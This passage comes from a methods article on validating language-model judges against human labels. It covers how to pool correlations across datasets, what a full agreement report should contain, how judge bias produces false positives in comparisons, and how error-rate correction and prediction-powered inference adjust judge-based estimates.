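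The prediction interval is wide partly because there are only four datasets. With ten datasets and the same mean and spread, it would run from −0.27 to 0.90. Even if the mean and τ were known exactly, it would run from −0.12 to 0.87, so most judges that vary this much would need a new check for each new task. Labelling more items in each of the original four datasets would barely narrow the interval, because sampling noise is already a small part of the variance.

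I-squared is the percentage of the observed variation that comes from real differences between datasets, and it is easy to misread as the amount of that variation. The same four correlations would have an I-squared of about 60% with 20 items per dataset and 99% with 1,000, because larger samples contain less noise. τ measures the amount of variation, but few readers can interpret it on Fisher's scale. When there are only a few correlations, listing them is clearer.

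Random-effects weights also take into account how much the correlations vary across datasets. For the three datasets with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the large dataset gets almost the same weight as the small ones, and the average is 0.55 instead of 0.74. When datasets differ this much, a very precise estimate for one adds little to what we know about the others.

The method assumes that the correlations measure the same kind of thing and that future datasets resemble the past ones. Four news datasets could give a narrow prediction interval that would be no guide to medical conversations. Bavaresco and colleagues tested language models as judges on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human labels covering many tasks. A model's agreement with people varied substantially with the dataset, the property being rated and the raters' expertise, so the causes of the spread are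 more interesting than the mean.

### When an average is still useful

Averages are most useful for comparing judges on the same datasets. Suppose judge A has correlations of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and judge B has 0.26, 0.45, 0.66 and 0.83. Neither judge's average is a good predictor of its correlation on a new dataset, but B leads on all four, by 0.06, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.03. The average lead is 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.07 based on the four differences. Dataset difficulty affects both judges, so it mostly cancels in the difference, as item difficulty does when two judges score the same items. The same reasoning applies when a developer checks each new version of a judge on a fixed collection.

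An average is also reasonable when the correlations are close together, the datasets use the same statistic and similar panels, and new items will resemble the old ones. A report should then give the lowest correlation beside the mean, because developers often need to know how badly the judge can do.

If the judge will score a known mix of tasks, the weights should match that mix. A company whose traffic is 70% customer questions and 30% programming could weight its two validation sets 70/30. Accuracy and absolute error are better suited to this averaging than correlation. If each validation set is representative of its kind of task, the weighted average of the two absolute errors is the expected error over the whole mix. But the weighted average of two correlations can be far from the correlation over the mix, as datasets A to D show.

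## What to report and what an agreement figure permits

The example line "r = 0.55, p < 0.001, averaged over three runs" omits most of what a reader needs to judge it. A fuller report of the same result takes one paragraph and a small table. This one is invented:

> The judge scored 600 summaries from 1 to 5. Each of three datasets supplied 200 summaries of 100 source texts. Within each dataset, the team correlated the judge's scores for single summaries with the mean scores of three trained annotators. The average r over the datasets, weighted equally, was 0.55 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.61, from a bootstrap that resampled source texts). The team ran the judge three times and averaged the correlations rather than the scores, because users will run it once per summary. Averaging the scores first gives 0.59. The judge was ExampleLM 4, version of 1 September 2026, at temperature 1, with the prompt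 in the appendix. Fourteen of its 1,800 replies contained no score, and a second request produced one each time. The team tuned the prompt on 80 other summaries and chose the statistic, the level and the number of runs before collecting the labels.

| Dataset | r (95% interval) | Reliability of the panel's mean | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) | 0.82 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
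| Research papers | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.67) | 0.80 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dialogues | 0.41 (0.28 to 0.52) | 0.62 | +0.7 | 1.0 |

A developer who saw the dialogue row would use this judge differently. The judge's correlation with human labels is low on dialogue partly because the labels are noisy, but correcting for the noise only narrows the gap with the news dataset from 0.25 to 0.21. The judge also scores dialogue summaries 0.7 points too high, so too many of them would pass a cut-off that works for news.

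Each entry has its own reason for being there.

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Statistic and level | The same scores give different figures for items and for systems |
| Items and source texts | Summaries of one text are not independent |
| Panel and its reliability | Noisy labels limit how high r can go |
| Interval | A p-value against zero shows only that some relation exists |
| Signed difference and absolute error | r stays the same if every score is too high |
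| Runs and how the team combined them | Averaged scores describe a judge that users also run several times |
| Version, prompt and temperature | Changing any of them can change the agreement |
| Unusable outputs | Leaving out difficult items can raise r |
| Results per dataset | A mean can hide a dataset on which the judge does badly |
| Tuning items and advance choices | Picking the best of several results inflates it |

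### Two approaches to a full report

Rao and Callison-Burch offer an eleven-item checklist, meant mostly to keep readers from misreading figures that researchers already have. Researchers should name the type of label before the statistic, state the level of aggregation, give the counts behind yes-or-no verdicts, and report the rates of ties, abstentions and invalid answers. If every label on a criterion is the same, they should report the counts and mark the correlation as not available, rather than drop the criterion or enter a zero.

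*BenGER*, the benchmark for German legal reasoning, pairs each way a judge can fail with a statistic that reveals it. Its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 45 solutions to exam cases from 0 to 100, and three reviewers graded each solution blind. People wrote 30 of the solutions, half of them with AI assistance, and language models wrote the other 15.

| Statistic | Written by people | Written by models | Failure it can reveal |
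|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.76 | 0.64 | Scores that don't rise and fall with the reviewers' |
| Spearman's rho | 0.76 | 0.49 | Wrong order |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 | Right order, but scores far from the reviewers' |
| Cohen's kappa at the pass mark | 0.60 | 0.40 | Good correlation, but wrong decisions at the cut-off |
| Reliability of the reviewers' mean | 0.84 for all 45 | 0.87 | Labels too noisy to test a judge |
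| Winning rate in the alternative annotator test | 0.60 | 0.00 | A judge that can't stand in for a reviewer |

The two approaches differ most in how they treat the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist has no entry for the panel's reliability, and they acknowledge that they assume the labels are reliable. The checklist also omits intervals and the judge's version, although they discuss intervals elsewhere in the paper. *BenGER* reports the reliability of one reviewer and of three, along with the judge's model name, run date, temperature, token limit and number of retries. Across three further runs, the judge's average difference from the reviewers changed by only a point or two.

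The legal report's agreement table gives a kappa for the pass mark but omits the four counts on the checklist, so readers can't see whether the judge tends to pass solutions that people fail or the reverse.

Either approach can produce a misleading headline figure. The abstract of *BenGER* reports a correlation of 0.76, which comes from solutions written by people. The benchmark's main purpose is to rank language models, so the correlation of 0.64 on solutions written by models is more relevant. That figure is based on 15 solutions, and its approximate 95% interval, from 0.19 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether the judge is worse on text written by models. A report should say which items the headline figure covers and whether they resemble those the judge will score in use.

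The benchmark also shows why a report should include the signed difference. Qwen3.5-397B, one of five additional judges, ranked the 12 systems almost the same way as GPT-5.4-mini (Spearman correlation 0.92), but it passed 88% of their solutions, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4-mini. Subtracting its measured offset relative to the human reviewers lowered its pass rate to 58%.

### Separate items for tuning and validation

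A developer who tunes a prompt against the validation labels will partly fit it to quirks of those items. Suppose ten prompts all have a true correlation of 0.55. On 50 items, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.10. The prompts share some of this error because they score the same items. If they share half of the error variance, the best of the ten measured correlations will be about 0.66 on average. On new items, the prompt that achieved it will average 0.55.

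Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on items that are not used to validate it. Tuning includes informal changes, such as rewording an instruction after reading a few disagreements. If the judge then does badly on the validation items, the developer can improve it but has to test the new version on fresh items.

Choosing the analysis after seeing the results has a similar effect. The six invented summaries at the start gave correlations from −1.00 to 0.79, depending on what the analyst averaged. A developer can prevent this by writing down the statistic, the level, the number of runs and the treatment of unusable outputs before anyone collects labels. Later analyses can still be useful if the report identifies them as later additions.

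### False positives from a judge with good agreement

Once a judge agrees well with human labels, researchers often run it on a large set of outputs and test whether one system or condition scores higher than another. Arawjo found that such tests can produce many false positives despite this agreement. For most agreement statistics on 1-to-5 ratings, the false positive rate was highest at values of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with Pearson's r.

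The reason is that a small bias towards one condition hardly affects a correlation but can decide a comparison. Suppose people's scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point in conditions A and B. The judge adds 0.2 points to every score in B, plus some random error in both. With 200 items in each condition, an ordinary two-group test gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with people | Chance of a false "significant" difference |
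|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.45 | 15% |
| 1 point | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.3 points | 0.95 | 48% |

The bias is the same in every row. Less random error raises the correlation, but it also makes the test more likely to detect the bias, which it can't distinguish from a real difference. Without any random error the correlation would be 0.995, so only an almost perfect correlation would rule out a bias of this size.

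Arawjo's simulations applied the same logic on a larger scale, to yes-or-no labels, 1-to-5 ratings and continuous scores, always with no true difference between the conditions. The judge's random error ranged from almost none to so much that its scores were barely better than guesses, and its bias reached 0.3 standard deviations. Each scenario ran 200 times. Without bias, the false positive rate stayed near 5% at every level of agreement, which confirms that bias caused the excess false positives.

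With yes-or-no labels, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false positive rate of about 37%. With numeric ratings, exact agreement and Gwet's AC1 were no safer than the other statistics, because the same value could occur with a low or a very high risk.

The simulations varied bias and random error independently, but a better judge may well have less of both, so these results don't mean that better judges are more dangerous in practice. A bias that is equal in all conditions does no harm. However, an overall agreement figure can't justify the test, because it can't show that the bias is equal.

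The problem also occurs outside simulations, with real essays. Arawjo took 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged the scores of six language-model judges. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the averaged scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66 with the mean of two trained raters, which many researchers would call "substantial". The judges' scores differed clearly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction.

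The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between the two topics, being busy and distance learning (p = 0.47). The judges scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that a careful researcher could be misled this way, but not how often that happens.

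Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example, shorter feedback was truly better by about 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge was biased toward long texts, so it rated the two versions almost equally. This happened despite an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human scores.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

One remedy is to measure the judge's mistakes on a labelled sample and correct the overall result for them. Suppose a judge accepts 51% of 10,000 answers as correct. People also label 200 more answers, drawn at random from the same source:

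| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People reject | 42 | 98 | 140 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones (its specificity). The correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.55, as in the example line.

If the true share of correct answers is x, the judge should accept 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) of them. Setting this equal to 0.51 gives x = 0.35. The general formula is

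corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates as well as in its overall rate. In simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity as above, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

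The correction requires a judge that is better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this as a true positive rate above the false positive rate, which makes the denominator positive. The proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires only a nonzero denominator, since the formula would also work for a judge that was reliably wrong. In practice, a denominator close to zero is almost as bad as zero. A denominator of 0.1 multiplies any error in the judge's measured rate by ten.

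The error rates must also be the same on the labelled answers and on the answers the judge scores in use. Suppose a new system writes longer answers, and the judge rejects only 60% of its incorrect ones. If 35% of the system's answers are correct, the judge accepts 57.5%, and a correction that still assumes the judge rejects 70% of incorrect answers estimates that 46% are correct. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. When comparing two systems, a developer should check the rates for each.

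Even if both conditions hold, the correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge verdicts are unlimited, both values must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. The threshold is higher when the true rate is far from 50%.

### Prediction-powered inference

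Prediction-powered inference also combines many judge scores with a few human labels, but it estimates the judge's average bias instead of its two error rates. In the example, the judge accepts 48% of the labelled answers and people accept 30%, so the estimated bias is 18 percentage points. Subtracting it from the judge's rate of 51% on the large set gives 33%.

A refined version decides how much weight the judge deserves:

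estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the simple subtraction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here the best weight is about 0.49, so the estimate is 0.30 + 0.49 × 0.03 = 0.31. The intervals below use standard large-sample formulas.

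| Method | Estimated share of correct answers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Human labels alone | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Correction for error rates | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The raw rate has by far the narrowest interval and is almost certainly wrong. With the best weight, the judge adds about as much information as 85 more human labels would. Arawjo gives the formula for this effective number of labels, where n is the number of labelled items and N the number of all items:

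effective labels = n ÷ [1 − r² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

With 200 labels, 10,200 answers in total and an r of 0.55, the effective sample size is about 285 labels. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, or an r of about 0.63, and considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the example has an r² of 0.30, which is between the two thresholds. Whether it is worth using depends mainly on how much 85 more labels would cost.

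The same idea works for significance tests, where the bias to correct is the difference in the judge's bias between conditions. Arawjo adapted nine common tests. In the simulations with randomly chosen labels, their average false positive rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%. In the essay example, the corrected test found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.31). When Arawjo reselected the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test was significant in 5% of the repetitions. The corrected tests also detected real differences more often than tests on the labelled items alone. A corrected paired t-test detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 48% of the time, compared with 23% using only the human labels.

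Subtracting the estimated bias from every score and then running an ordinary test would not be enough, because the bias estimate comes from a small sample and the test would not account for its uncertainty.

Prediction-powered inference depends on drawing the labelled items at random from the items under study. A comparison of conditions needs a sample that includes all of them, and a paired test needs human labels for the same items in each condition. If people label only the suspicious or easy cases, the estimated bias may not apply to the rest. In Arawjo's simulations of such selective labelling, the highest false positive rate among the corrected tests was 59%.

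The correction for error rates is safer than subtracting the bias if the labelled set has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the set being evaluated. Suppose a developer labels 100 of each. The judge would accept 90 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones, or 60% overall, against a human rate of 50%. Subtracting this 10-point bias from the judge's rate of 51% on the evaluated set would give 41%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so the correction for error rates still gives 35%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set.

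Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and advises against using the method with fewer than 15. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the estimated bias is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per condition, one in each direction, and disclosing them. The labelled items must also be separate from those used to tune the judge. A judge tuned on the labelled items will make fewer errors on those items than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.
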